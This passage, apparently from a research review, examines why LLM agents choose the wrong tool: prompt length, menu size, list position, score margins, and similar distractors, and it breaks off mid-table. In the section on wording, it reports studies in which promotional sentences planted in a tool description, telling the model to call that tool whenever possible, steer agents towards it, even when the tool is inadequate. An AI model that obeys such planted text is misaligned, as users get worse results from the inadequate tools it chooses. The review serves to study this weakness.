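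That choice leaves the padded prompts too short for an exact comparison. A HotpotQA candidate averages 90.2 tokens and a MIMIC candidate 116.4, so going from 5 candidates to 160 adds about 14,000 tokens for HotpotQA and 18,000 for MIMIC. The longest padding adds roughly half that many. GPT-5.4's results with 640 candidates have no comparable control, because those prompts are about ten times as long as the longest padding and Lin and colleagues report no padding results for that model.

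The filler is also unusually easy to ignore. It consists of a statement that it has no bearing on the question or the choices, repeated up to 160 times. With a tool definition, a model has to read at least part of the text to find out whether the tool is relevant. So 7,520 tokens of filler may be much easier for a model to handle than 7,520 tokens of tool definitions.

Real tool lists are also often far longer. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) describes a documented set-up in which 58 tools took about 55,000 tokens, and mentions others above 134,000. In *Tool Attention Is All You Need* (2026), 120 simulated tools took 47,312 tokens per turn. At those rates, the longest padding Lin and colleagues used is only as long as the descriptions of about 8 tools from the documented set-up or 19 of the simulated ones.

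A test on MIMIC with Llama-3.1-8B also strengthens their case. It compared lists of short wrong candidates with lists of long ones. The average prompt had 11,693 tokens with 80 long candidates and 13,120 with 160 short ones, so the number of options doubled while the length rose by only 12%. Making candidates longer did not consistently reproduce the decline that came from adding candidates. The test covered only one model on one dataset, and a longer wrong answer may also give the model more grounds for rejecting it.

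The dataset statistics may provide the better argument against prompt length as the cause. In the test on scientific papers, a candidate averages 8.8 tokens, so even 160 of them take only about 1,400. Product categories and exam answers are nearly as short, with totals of about 2,200 tokens. Accuracy fell on all three datasets as the list grew. One or two thousand extra tokens are unlikely to have caused this by length alone, since several times as much padding had little effect on HotpotQA. But a longer list of short candidates probably also contains closer alternatives to the right answer, so the result doesn't establish that the number of options is the cause.

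### Experiments in which length alone does harm

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, reached a much less favourable conclusion about long prompts. They took short problems and inserted up to 30,000 tokens of filler between the information needed and the question. To check that a model could still find the information, they asked it in a separate run to recite the problem word for word.

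MMLU, an exam with four answer options, is the closest of their four tasks to a menu of tools. Without filler, Llama-3.1-8B scored about 63% on it and Mistral-7B about 54%. The table gives the change in percentage points for four kinds of filler.

| Filler | Llama, 7,500 tokens | Llama, 30,000 | Mistral, 7,500 | Mistral, 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays, between problem and question | −21.4 | −24.2 | −13.9 | −20.3 |
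| Whitespace, between problem and question | −15.9 | −20.2 | −9.2 | −14.0 |
| Whitespace, before the problem | −12.1 | −19.4 | −5.5 | −10.1 |
| Masked tokens, between problem and question | −15.9 | −21.1 | −7.5 | −11.8 |

The number of options stayed at four throughout, so it did not cause these losses. Llama had not lost track of the text either, since it recited 97.0% of the problems exactly both without filler and with 30,000 tokens of essays. Masking, the most radical of the four treatments, blocked the model from attending to the filler at all, so only the distance between the problem and the question still differed from the short version. Putting whitespace before the problem leaves that distance unchanged, but accuracy still fell. Du and colleagues connect the losses with earlier work on how training accustoms a model to some positions in a text more than others.

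Both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B, and their results at almost the same length seem to conflict. About 7,500 tokens of padding changed its accuracy by +1.5 points on HotpotQA and −8.5 on MIMIC, but by −15.9 on MMLU, where the padding was only whitespace. The difference may be partly due to how long the prompts were before padding. An MMLU question is short, and Llama lost 11.5 points with the first 3,750 tokens of whitespace but only another 4.4 with the next 3,750. The MIMIC prompts already had about 3,700 tokens with just 5 candidates. If the first few thousand tokens cause most of the loss, much of it had already happened before Lin and colleagues added any padding. This is only a guess, because the tasks and the wording of the filler also differ.

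Larger commercial models were less affected. With 30,000 tokens of whitespace, GPT-4o lost 1.0 point on MMLU and Gemini 2.0 lost 3.9. A Claude model appears to have lost 67.6 points, but that figure deserves little weight. It would put the model at 14.6%, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the model probably failed to answer in the required form. The same table also has identical Claude results for two unrelated tasks, which looks like a copying error.

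Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tests 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its main experiment places one relevant sentence among essays or scientific papers and asks a question about it, varying only the length of the surrounding text. Accuracy fell for every model as the text grew, and it fell faster when the question had less in common with the sentence that answered it. This mismatch is fairly common for agents, because users seldom phrase requests in the vocabulary of a tool definition.

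Chroma also added one or four sentences that resembled the right one but did not answer the question. Even one lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the harm increased as the text got longer. Length and similarity therefore seem to worsen each other's effects. If filler does harm only when the alternatives are close to the right one, a padding control with easy alternatives will underestimate the effect of length on a real tool list. Chroma has a commercial interest in concluding that long prompts do harm, because it works on retrieval, which finds the relevant text so that the model need not read everything. Its experiments are simple enough for others to check, and it published its code.

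### Newer models

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, still lose some accuracy when the prompt contains irrelevant text. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) placed passages from Shakespeare's plays in front of problems. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored 89.6% with and without the passages. Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.5-27B and Kimi K2 Thinking lost between 1.5 and 3.6 points, while gpt-oss-120b fell much further, from 78.3% to 57.6%. All five models lost between 2.5 and 9.8 points on 400 olympiad mathematics problems.

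The models also reasoned much less. On GPQA-Diamond, gpt-oss-120b dropped from 10,762 reasoning tokens per question to 3,711. Rodionov and colleagues found that most of the reduction came after a model had found its first candidate answer, when it would normally check its work. They then cut the last 64 tokens from nearly finished reasoning by Qwen3-32B and had the model continue with different amounts of irrelevant text in the prompt. It stopped reasoning within 64 tokens in 21% of cases with no irrelevant text and in 46% with 16,000 tokens of it. So a long prompt can make a model settle on an answer sooner, even when it has recognised the extra text as irrelevant.

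Gemma and gpt-oss-120b lost accuracy mostly on problems of medium or high difficulty. If tool selection followed the same pattern, a long list of tools would rarely affect obvious choices but would make errors more likely on difficult ones. However, the study did not test tool selection, which seldom requires thousands of tokens of reasoning.

*ATLAS* (2026) compares 26 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on long-context tasks of 8,000 to a million tokens. Up to 128,000 tokens, most models lose a similar number of points each time the length doubles. Beyond that, some models' scores drop abruptly. GLM-4.7's score fell from 30.1 at 128,000 tokens to 7.0 at 256,000, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell by 12.0 points over the same step. A steep drop in tool-selection accuracy with a very large tool list could therefore come from a model's general difficulty with long text, even when the list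 fits in its context window.

### Holding the tools fixed

In *Tool-Schema Compression Enables Agentic RAG Under Constrained Context Budgets* (2026), Sakizli, who develops software that compresses tool definitions, shortened the prompt while keeping the same tools. The definitions of the agents' 28 tools took about 11,000 tokens in the usual JSON format and about 5,500 after compression. With a context window of 32,768 tokens, the scores of four of the five models differed by no more than one point between the two versions. The fifth, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, scored 12 points higher with the compressed version. The scores are for final answers, and many of the questions did not require a tool, so the results are limited evidence about tool selection.

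*TSCG* (2026), Sakizli's paper on the compression software itself, reports larger gains, but for small models they came from a change in format rather than from fewer tokens. With 50 tools, Gemma 3 4B rose from 24.3% to 87.5% and Mistral 7B from 30.0% to 75.3%. Compression also replaces JSON with structured plain text, and when Sakizli compared the compressed definitions with uncompressed plain text, the gains of these small models vanished or reversed. The three frontier models mostly did better with compressed definitions than with full ones given as text, by 3.3 to 34.1 points in five of six comparisons, while GPT-5.2 lost 6.6 points in the sixth. Length may have contributed to the frontier models' gains, since compression both rewrites and shortens the definitions.

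In some tests, accuracy hardly changed even though the number of tools and the prompt length both increased. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) tested models on 31 requests, once with only the relevant tool definitions and again with 128, the rest drawn from unrelated domains. Average accuracy with ordinary JSON calls fell by 2.3 points, less than one request. *ToolDreamer* (2025) found similarly steady results for GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 when it added randomly chosen distractors, up to 128 tools for GPT-4.1 and about 50 for Qwen3, the most its context window could hold. These tests can't separate the effect of length from the effect of more options, but unless the two cancelled out, neither did much harm to these models at these sizes, with unrelated distractors.

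### What length can explain

A longer prompt can lower accuracy by itself. Small models choosing among only four options can score 20 points lower when blank space is added to the prompt, and some newer models answer worse when the question follows a few scenes of Shakespeare. An agent built on such a model would probably choose tools less accurately in a long prompt, even if its set of tools stayed the same.

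Prompt length is a poor explanation for most of the decline that Lin and colleagues measured. Llama-3.1-8B lost 33.1 points on HotpotQA when the number of candidates rose from 5 to 160, but lost nothing when padding added about half as many tokens as the extra candidates. For length to explain the whole drop, either the second half of those tokens would have to cause all of it, or ordinary text would have to be far more harmful than the padding. The results of Du and colleagues give the second possibility some support, but the effect they found is much smaller. At 7,500 tokens, Llama lost 5.5 points more with essays than with whitespace.

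The separate effects of prompt length and number of options are still unknown for tool menus, because no one seems to have varied the number of real tools while holding the total number of tokens constant and scoring the choice itself. Sakizli came closest, more or less by accident. In one test he gave Claude Sonnet 4 between 50 and 300 synthetic tools and filled most of the rest of its 200,000-token window with retrieved documents, which kept the prompt about the same length. With definitions in JSON, the model answered 76.7% of questions correctly with 50 tools, 80.0% with 100, 83.3% with 200 and 76.7% with 300. These scores show no sign of a decline, but they are consistent with a set of 30 questions, each worth 3.3 points, which would give the test little power to detect one. The test also again scored answers rather than tool choices, and the amount of retrieved text fell as the number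 of tools rose.

### The missing experiment

A proper version would use real tool definitions and put the correct tool on every menu. With definitions of 200 tokens and a fixed total of 40,000, the conditions might look like this:

| Tools on the menu | Tokens of definitions | Tokens of filler | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,000 | 38,000 | 40,000 |
| 40 | 8,000 | 32,000 | 40,000 |
| 160 | 32,000 | 8,000 | 40,000 |

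Any difference between the rows would come from replacing filler with tools. Running the same three menus at a total of 80,000 tokens would show what effect length has when the tools stay the same, and whether extra tools do more harm in a longer prompt.

The filler is the hardest part to get right. It should be text that an agent might plausibly have in its prompt, such as old tool results or pages of product documentation, and the experimenter should try more than one kind. Prompt lengths should be matched in tokens, not just characters. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) padded prompts with whitespace to a fixed number of characters and still got unequal token counts, because tokenizers divide whitespace differently. It also reported separate results for prompts whose token counts differed by no more than 5%.

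A second design uses no filler. *The ROI of Small Examples* (2026) compares prompts of equal total length that contain either a few long worked examples or many short ones. The equivalent for tools would be to compare 20 definitions of 400 tokens each with 80 definitions of 100 tokens each. The shorter definitions carry less information, but every token belongs to a real option. If accuracy fell with the number of tools in both designs, neither the filler nor the shorter definitions could easily explain the drop.

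The sample would have to be much larger than in most tool experiments. At around 90% accuracy, the difference between two independent runs of 150 requests each has a standard error of about 3.5 points, which falls to 1.3 with 1,000 requests each. Using the same requests on every menu would normally reduce it further. The correct tool should also appear equally often in each part of the list, since Lin and colleagues found that models are biased towards early candidates.

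Finally, the experimenter would have to control which tools they add, so that larger menus do not also contain more near-duplicates of the correct tool. One solution is to include the same few similar distractors in every menu and add only unrelated tools to make the menu larger.

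## How the correct option loses: score margins and list order

Lin and colleagues examined accuracy, the scores their models gave every candidate, and the list positions of the models' choices. The scores show how narrowly the correct candidate won or lost. As the list grew, the correct candidate's lead shrank and the models' choices shifted towards the top.

### Scores and margins

A language model writes one token at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every token it could write next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Researchers usually add logarithms instead, so the score of option *i*, whose answer consists of the tokens *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on, is

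*s*ᵢ = log P(*t*₁ | prompt) + log P(*t*₂ | prompt, *t*₁) + …

A score of zero means certainty, and less likely answers have more negative scores. The score margin is the gap between the correct option and its closest rival:

margin = *s*(correct) − highest *s*(wrong).

Suppose a user asks what is in her calendar tomorrow and the menu has three tools.

| Tool | Probability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| `find_events` (correct) | 0.70 | −0.36 |
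| `create_event` | 0.20 | −1.61 |
| `get_forecast` | 0.10 | −2.30 |

The margin is −0.36 − (−1.61) = 1.25, so the correct tool is *e*^1.25 ≈ 3.5 times as likely as `create_event`. If the margin were negative, the model's most likely answer would be wrong.

Scores for real tool names are harder to compare because each extra token usually lowers the total score, so long names tend to score worse. Lin and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by numbering their candidates, so every answer was a number between two tags and took six to eight tokens. They also recalculated the margins using the average score per token.

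### The shrinking margin

On HotpotQA, the per-token margin shrank for all three models, and for the two smaller ones it became negative.

| Model | N = 5 | N = 160 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 1.97 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.57 | −0.10 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.75 | −0.45 |

Llama's average margin was negative even though the model answered 57.5% of the questions correctly with 160 candidates. If it picks the number with the highest score, most of its margins were positive. The average can then only be negative if the correct option trailed by more, on average, when Llama was wrong than it led by when Llama was right. Many of Llama's errors were therefore probably not near misses.

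Lin and colleagues attribute the shrinking margin mainly to the model's falling confidence in the correct answer, rather than to stronger distractors. Llama's score for the correct candidate fell sharply as the list grew, while the distractors' scores stayed fairly stable.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the scores. The probabilities of all the answers can't add up to more than one, so adding a tool lowers the score of every other option. In the example above, the three tools have probabilities in the ratio 7 : 2 : 1. Suppose the developer adds a tool with a weight of 4 on the same scale, along with several weak ones that together weigh 6. The weights now total 20, so `find_events` has a probability of 7/20, or 0.35, and a score of −1.05. The tool with a weight of 4 is now the best distractor, with a probability of 4/20, or 0.20, and a score of −1.61.

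The correct tool's score has dropped by 0.69 while the best distractor's score is unchanged, so the margin has fallen from 1.25 to 0.56. Lin and colleagues saw the same pattern, but here the model still favours `find_events` over the original two tools as strongly as before, and the margin shrank only because a stronger distractor was added. Some shrinkage is likely on any long list, since the best of 159 wrong candidates will usually score higher than the best of 4. The decline in the margin is well supported, but its explanation is not yet settled.

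### Choices crowd towards the front

The correct candidates in these tests were spread evenly through the list, so an unbiased model would pick from each fifth about 20% of the time. With 160 candidate diagnoses on MIMIC, the models' choices were distributed as follows.

| Model | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 69% | 14% | 6% | 6% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81% | 13% | 4% | 1% | 1% |
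| Qwen3-30B | 46% | 19% | 14% | 14% | 9% |

This crowding limits accuracy. The correct diagnosis is in the first fifth of the list only 20% of the time, so Llama can be right there in at most 20% of cases, however often it chooses from that fifth. Its choices from the other four fifths can add at most 19 percentage points, which gives a ceiling of 39%. The same calculation gives about 49% for Phi-4-mini and 76% for Qwen3-30B. Phi-4-mini's actual accuracy was 9.0%, so it must also have chosen badly within the part of the list it favoured.

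A model that picks early candidates might be favouring their small numbers rather than their positions. To check this, Lin and colleagues reversed the numbering, so that the first candidate had the largest number. Choices still moved towards the front as the list grew.

They also varied the position of the correct candidate. With 80 candidates on HotpotQA, they first found the distractor that Llama scored highest when the correct candidate was missing, then inserted the correct candidate at different points in the list. The later it appeared, the lower its probability and the more often the model still chose that distractor. Because the list's contents stayed the same, this is good causal evidence that position matters. The effect was not perfectly smooth, and some of the stronger models recovered slightly when the correct candidate was near the end.

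Llama and Phi-4-mini both chose mostly from the front of the list, but neither favored early candidates in its attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next step of processing. Llama's weights were fairly even across the 80 candidates, and Phi-4-mini's were higher for late ones. Raw attention weights therefore can't be used to predict the choice. The bias could still arise in the attention layers, because the weights show only how much attention a candidate got and not what the model did with it.

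### Grouping and shuffling as tests

If long lists cause the errors, splitting them up should help, and if order causes them, changing the order should. Lin and colleagues tried both. For grouping, the model picks a winner from each small group, then chooses among the winners in the same way until one candidate is left. For shuffling, it chooses from the full list in several random orders, and a final call decides among the candidates it picked. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA with 160 candidates:

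| Method | Accuracy | Model calls per question | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| One list | 57.5% | 1 | 2.46 |
| Shuffling | 76.5% | 5.76 | 8.74 |
| Grouping | 71.0% | 42 | 6.04 |

The paper's summary lists both gains as roughly 20 percentage points, but in the detailed figures the gain from grouping on HotpotQA is only 13.5 points. Chain-of-thought prompting raised accuracy, but accuracy still fell as lists got longer, and the prompting did little to improve the margins or the crowding.

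Grouping reduces the number of options per decision, shortens each prompt, and keeps every candidate near the top of its list, so a gain could come from any of these three changes. It also means that a correct candidate that loses once is eliminated. The 42 calls are consistent with groups of five, with 32 groups in the first round, then 7, 2 and 1. The correct candidate would then have to win four times, and a final accuracy of 71% would mean an average success rate of about 92% per round. Groups of 10 or 20 did better than smaller ones, presumably because they need fewer rounds.

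Shuffling is the cleaner test, since every list still has 160 candidates and the same length, but its result is in doubt. When Lin and colleagues repeated the procedure with five random seeds and the same dataset, model and number of candidates, average accuracy was 54.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.0. That is 22 points below the figure in the table and slightly below the accuracy with one list. The two results can't both describe the same procedure, and if the lower one is right, shuffling did not help.

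### Changed answers and lost accuracy

Two studies from October 2026 measure how the order of options affects a model's choice from lists of up to 32. Both are about "System One" models, which return a probability for each option in a single step without writing any text. The best known of these models is Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe.

Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Consider, Then Choose*, added options while keeping the questions the same, which isolates the effect of menu size. They adapted Qwen3-8B to this kind of task and had it classify customers' banking requests and newsgroup posts. With two labels to choose from, shuffling the order of the labels changed 4.7% of the model's answers on the banking task and 5.3% on the newsgroup task. With 20 labels, shuffling changed 17.0% and 18.7%.

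To find out why order matters more in longer lists, the researchers asked the model a separate yes-or-no question about each label, so order could have no effect. By this measure, the model was unsure of its best label in 7% of questions with two labels and 24% of questions with 20. Shuffling the list changed only 7% of the answers it was most certain about, but more than a third of the least certain ones. Longer lists therefore seem to make order matter more because they produce more close decisions. The probability the model reported when it saw the whole list hardly reflected this uncertainty, averaging at least 93% even for the uncertain questions.

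Decisions can be close even when the list is short. On MMLU-Pro, a hard exam with ten options per question, shuffling the options changed 44.4% of Qwen3-8B's answers, far more than on the banking task, which has 20.

Huang and colleagues then removed the effect of order by keeping the few labels that did best in the separate judgements and comparing them in rotation. With 20 labels, average accuracy over both tasks and two models was 73.8%, compared with 73.0% for a single list. Order had changed many answers but barely reduced accuracy, because it corrected about as many answers as it made wrong. A high rate of changed answers therefore doesn't prove that accuracy fell, though lists of 160 might be different, as the crowding on MIMIC suggests.

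Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, found the same cancellation in Jev itself. When they reversed the options on 1,700 exam questions, one version lost 113 correct answers and gained 120. They also added a control that most tests of order lack, sending each question eight times in the same order as well as in eight different presentations. The share of questions on which Jev changed its choice was about 26 percentage points higher with reordering than with plain repetition. For six ordinary language models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the difference was only 2.1 to 7.2 points. Much of what looks like sensitivity to order in such models may therefore be random variation between runs.

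Song and colleagues also report that Jev changed its choice on about 21% of legal questions with 4 options and on 68% to 74% of those with 32. This difference can't be attributed to menu size, because the questions also differed between menu sizes, and those with more options may have been harder.

### Order in tool choice

List order affects tool selection most when nothing else distinguishes the tools. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, gave models two copies of the same tool. GPT-4.1 made a correct call to the first copy in 80.2% of cases and to the second in 13.6%. For Qwen2.5-7B the figures were 76.7% and 0.0%.

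In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave models five real tools that did the same job, such as five weather services, and rotated the list so that each tool came first equally often. They measured position bias as the share of choices that would have to change for every list position to be chosen equally often. This share ranged from 17% for Qwen3-235B to 50% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp; the maximum possible was 80%. Position usually mattered less when a model strongly favoured one of the five tools.

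Newer models also choose tools partly by their position in the list, though they don't always favor the first. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, found that GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini each picked the first of two identical tools about 72 percentage points more often than the second, or roughly 86% to 14%. In his exploratory tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first of two neutral listings only 21% of the time. But when Li and colleagues gave the same Claude model two tools for placing an order that differed only in name, it chose the first every time. The two studies used different prompts and tools, and such differences can evidently reverse a model's position bias.

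Two studies varied both the order and number of tools. Blankenstein and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B between two and five sentiment-analysis tools. Bias depended more on which tools were included than on how many, and it did not rise or fall steadily with the number. Li and colleagues tested five models released in 2026 and found that position usually decided the choice between two tools, while differences in the tools' definitions had a clearer effect with three or five. Both studies stopped at five tools, and nearly all the choices were between tools that could do the job equally well, so neither can show whether agents miss the correct tool more often when it is at the bottom of a long list.

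List order had much smaller effects in tests with only one correct tool. When one of Wang's two tools couldn't handle the request, for example because a weather service didn't cover the region, GPT-5.4-nano chose the right one regardless of order. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) uses longer tool lists and places the correct tool either first or tenth for 2,795 requests.

| Model | Correct tool first | Correct tool tenth |
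|---|---|---|
| Jev | 78% | 80% |
| Liquid d1 | 69% | 74% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 80% | 67% |

GPT-6 Luna's loss of 13 points is large enough to matter in practice, while the other two models did slightly better with the correct tool at the end. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) tested 15 tools in five orders, and instruction-tuned models with at least 4 billion parameters scored close to 100% at every position. With two requests per tool, each model made only ten choices per position. The near-perfect scores also suggest that the requests were easy, and order should matter least for easy requests, judging by the results of Huang and colleagues.

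Tests with one correct tool have therefore not shown a preference for early options as large as in the MIMIC results, but the longest list in these tests had 15 tools. Nobody seems to have repeated the insertion experiment with a hundred or more real tool definitions.

### Wording in tool choice

The wording of a tool's definition can affect the model's choice more than the tool's position in the list. Faghih and colleagues took two otherwise identical tools and added one sentence to the description of one of them. The sentence said that the tool was the most effective function for the purpose and that the model should call it whenever possible. Averaged over both orders, GPT-4.1 used that tool 7.5 times as often as the other, and combining several such edits raised the ratio above 11. Because both tools work, GPT-4.1 still made a correct call about as often as before.

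Praise does more harm when the tools differ. Wang gave models a choice of two tools, one of which had a numeric limit too low for the task, such as a 5 MB limit for a 300 MB file. GPT-5.4-nano picked the inadequate tool in 16% of trials when the descriptions were plain and in 51% when that tool's description contained four kinds of praise. With the limits in separate fields and no praise, it picked the adequate tool 88% of the time. Wang's main results are provisional because he has not yet completed a blind rating of the phrases.

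Small details in the parameter schema can have a similar effect. Li and colleagues compared two email tools that differed in the name of one parameter. Models chose the tool with `recipient_id` over the one with `to` in only 1% to 10% of trials. When `to` was renamed `receiver` instead, they chose the renamed version in 35% to 51% of trials. The models may have taken `recipient_id` to mean an account number, which the requests did not supply.

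In another comparison, only one of the email tools could send a copy to a second person. When the request asked for a copy, all five models chose that tool every time, even when it was listed second. But when that tool also had a parameter named `recipient_id`, three of the models chose it in 53% to 67% of trials, and in the other trials they picked a tool that could not send a copy.

A longer tool list is more likely to include a wrong tool with an exaggerated description, or a correct tool whose parameter name is more awkward than a competitor's. A single promotional description may attract most of the choices. In an exploratory test by Wang with five tools that could all do the job, DeepSeek-V3, o4-mini and GPT-5.4-mini picked the one with sales language in every trial, regardless of its position in the list. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked it in 47% of trials, compared with the 20% expected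 from random choice.

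## Tools that resemble each other

As a developer adds tools, it becomes more likely that one will closely resemble the correct one. Several experiments have kept the number of tools fixed and changed only how similar they are. In two of them, greater similarity lowered selection accuracy by 18 to 30 percentage points with 20 tools or fewer, while a third found almost no loss. Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure similarity, since they usually compare the wording of tool definitions and ignore what the tools do.

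### Similar text and similar jobs

Most researchers start by turning each tool's description into an embedding, a long list of numbers that a model computes so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two tools is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings **a** and **b**:

cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

The product on top multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results, and |**a**| and |**b**| are their lengths. Vectors that point in the same direction give 1, and unrelated texts give values closer to 0.

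An older version of the measure uses word counts in place of embeddings, which makes it easy to work out by hand. Consider three calendar tools:

| Tool | Description |
|---|---|
| `create_event` | Add an event to the calendar |
| `update_event` | Change an event in the calendar |
| `schedule_meeting` | Book a meeting |

The first two descriptions have six words each and share four of them, so their cosine is 4/6, or 0.67. The first and third share no words, so their cosine is 0. But if the user asks to move her dentist's appointment to Friday, `create_event` is the wrong tool and would leave her with two appointments. For a new meeting, either `create_event` or `schedule_meeting` would work. Embeddings better capture the similarity between those two tools, because they reflect that a meeting is a kind of event. They don't help much in distinguishing creating an event from updating one, since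 both involve the same objects and nearly the same vocabulary.

The right tool can also depend on what the agent has already done. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026) uses 100 synthetic tools, including several kinds of distractor. One kind is relevant but wrong, such as `create_event` when the task is to change an existing event. Another is premature, such as `update_event` before the agent has found the event's ID.

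Researchers who pick distractors by embedding similarity risk picking tools that would also have worked. *ToolSense* (2026) pairs each tool with its four nearest neighbours and assumes that they do different jobs, but one of its examples is a pair of overlapping enterprise search services. *Enabling Extensible Embodied Capabilities with Tools* (2026), a study of tools for robots, guards against this by starting with the most similar tools and keeping only those that cannot run successfully in the robot's current situation.

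### From 5 skills to 200

Li's *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (January 2026) tested library size, similarity and text length in one set-up. It is separate from the metadata study by Li, Qiao and Gao. The models chose among skills, which are much like tools. Each skill has a name, a one-line description, and instructions for the model to follow after choosing it. The study tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024, so the accuracy figures are out of date, but the comparisons between conditions are still useful.

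The library has 200 skills across eight subject areas, such as mathematics, coding and translation. Each area has five categories, and each category has five skill templates of varying specificity. A typical entry is "Calculate Sum: Calculate the sum of the given numbers". For the main test, Li drew libraries of different sizes at random, wrote requests that each matched one skill in the library, and asked the model to reply with that skill's identifier. The test measures only selection accuracy, because the model never carries out the skill.

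Both models scored above 90% with up to 20 skills, but accuracy fell steadily beyond 30 and reached about 20% at 200. Accuracy rose slightly between 5 and 20 skills, which Li attributes to the smallest libraries lacking a good match for some requests. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the procedure, since every request was written for a skill already in the library.

The larger libraries had longer prompts, and Li notes that this test did not separate the effect of library size from that of prompt length. The larger libraries also had more skills that resembled each other. If N skills are drawn at random from the 200, each has on average 4(N − 1)/199 others from its own category, which is 0.4 at N = 20, 2.0 at N = 100 and 4 at N = 200.

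Confusion within categories could account for much of the curve. Suppose a model always found the right category and then guessed among its skills. It would get one skill's worth of requests right in each category, so its accuracy would be the number of categories in the library divided by the number of skills. Twenty random skills cover 16.5 categories on average, which gives 83%. A hundred cover 38.8, which gives 39%, and the full library has 200 skills in 40 categories, which gives 20%. Li's models did better than this at 20 skills, so they could tell some skills in a category apart, but their score at 200 is about what the guessing model would get. The match could be a coincidence. Counting how many wrong choices came from the right category would show whether it is.

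### Adding competitors

Li then controlled similarity directly by starting with 5, 10, 15 or 20 distinct skills and adding zero, one or two competitors for each. A competitor has a similar description but performs a different operation. For example, given the numbers 3, 7 and 2, `calculate_sum` returns 12, while its competitor `compute_average` returns 4.

GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini both scored 100% when no skill had a similar competitor, even with 20 skills. Adding one competitor per skill lowered accuracy by 7 to 30 points, and adding two lowered it by 17 to 63, depending on the model and the number of skills. GPT-4o's accuracy fell less. With ten skills and two competitors for each, GPT-4o scored 70% and GPT-4o-mini scored 37%.

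Adding competitors also made Li's libraries larger, so the fairest comparison is between two libraries of 20 skills. Accuracy was 18 to 30 points lower with ten pairs of competing skills than with 20 distinct ones, although the prompts must have been about equally long.

GPT-4o-mini's 37% is barely above the 33% it would get by finding the right group of three and guessing. Even a small model from 2024 should be able to tell a sum from an average, so some competitors were probably closer to the original skill than in that example. In a later experiment on choosing in two stages, Li used groups such as "Calculate Sum", "Compute Total" and "Sum Numbers". All three would return 12 for the numbers above, but only the first counts as correct, so many of the errors in that experiment may have been good choices.

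### Longer instructions

The length of a skill's instructions had little effect on selection accuracy in Li's test, though Li had expected longer instructions to make selection harder. Li put each skill's full instructions in the prompt next to its description, using versions of about 30, 100 and 300 tokens and libraries of 10, 20, 50, 100 and 150 skills. For both models, the accuracy curves for the three lengths largely overlapped, with differences mostly within the standard error, and all three fell sharply beyond 50 skills.

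The result also helps separate the effect of prompt length from that of the number of skills. With 150 skills, switching from short to long instructions increased their total length from about 4,500 tokens to 45,000, but accuracy hardly changed. Ten skills with long instructions and 100 with short ones both have about 3,000 tokens of instructions, but accuracy was high with ten and much lower with 100.

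One caution is that Li generated the instructions from templates, with standard passages on error handling and output format that may be easy for a model to skip. Another is that the library of 100 contained more similar skills as well as more skills overall, so the equal-length comparison is evidence against prompt length as the cause but doesn't show whether the number of skills or their similarity is responsible.

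### Random and similar distractors

*Mem2ActBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared similar and unrelated distractor tools. The benchmark has 400 requests that leave out details the user gave in earlier conversations, such as which flight they mean. Each menu held the correct tool, either alone or with one or four distractors. In one version the distractors were drawn at random from the tool library, and in the other they were the tools most similar to the correct one.

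| Measure | Distractors | 1 tool | 2 tools | 5 tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection accuracy | Random | 94.5% | 95.5% | 93.5% |
| Selection accuracy | Similar | 94.5% | 78.0% | 69.75% |
| Correct tool and all arguments | Random | 18.25% | 18.0% | 17.0% |
| Correct tool and all arguments | Similar | 18.25% | 16.5% | 14.25% |

With five tools, the score was 23.75 points lower when the distractors were similar to the correct tool than when they were random. Neither noise nor the number of options can explain the gap, because sampling error is only two or three points and the menus were the same size. The first similar distractor lowered the score by 16.5 points, and the next three together lowered it by another 8.25. Random distractors made no clear difference. With a single tool, the score was 94.5%, so about one request in twenty failed for reasons other than confusing two tools.

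The effect on finished calls was much smaller, because the model usually got an argument wrong anyway. When it chose the correct tool, its arguments matched the answer key less well with four similar distractors than with none (F1 scores of 22.64 and 29.88). Similar tools may also make it harder for the model to fill in parameters, but the two scores cover different sets of requests, because each includes only those where the model chose the correct tool.

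Shen and colleagues used Qwen2.5 models, which date from 2024, and a current model might tell similar tools apart more easily. They also don't describe checking whether the similar distractors could have done the job. In their example of a close pair, one tool searches and the other books, so the two differ in function, but other pairs in the library may not.

### Similar tools that can help

*TOOLMATH* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found much smaller effects. The researchers turned the steps of worked solutions to mathematics problems into 12,369 small Python tools. For each problem, the correct tools come from its own solution and the distractors from other problems. They added 5, 10, 20 or 50 distractors at five levels of similarity and scored the final answer, not the choice of tool.

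Here are the results for Llama 3-8B on problems that need four dependent steps. With no distractors, it solved 39%.

| Distractors | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
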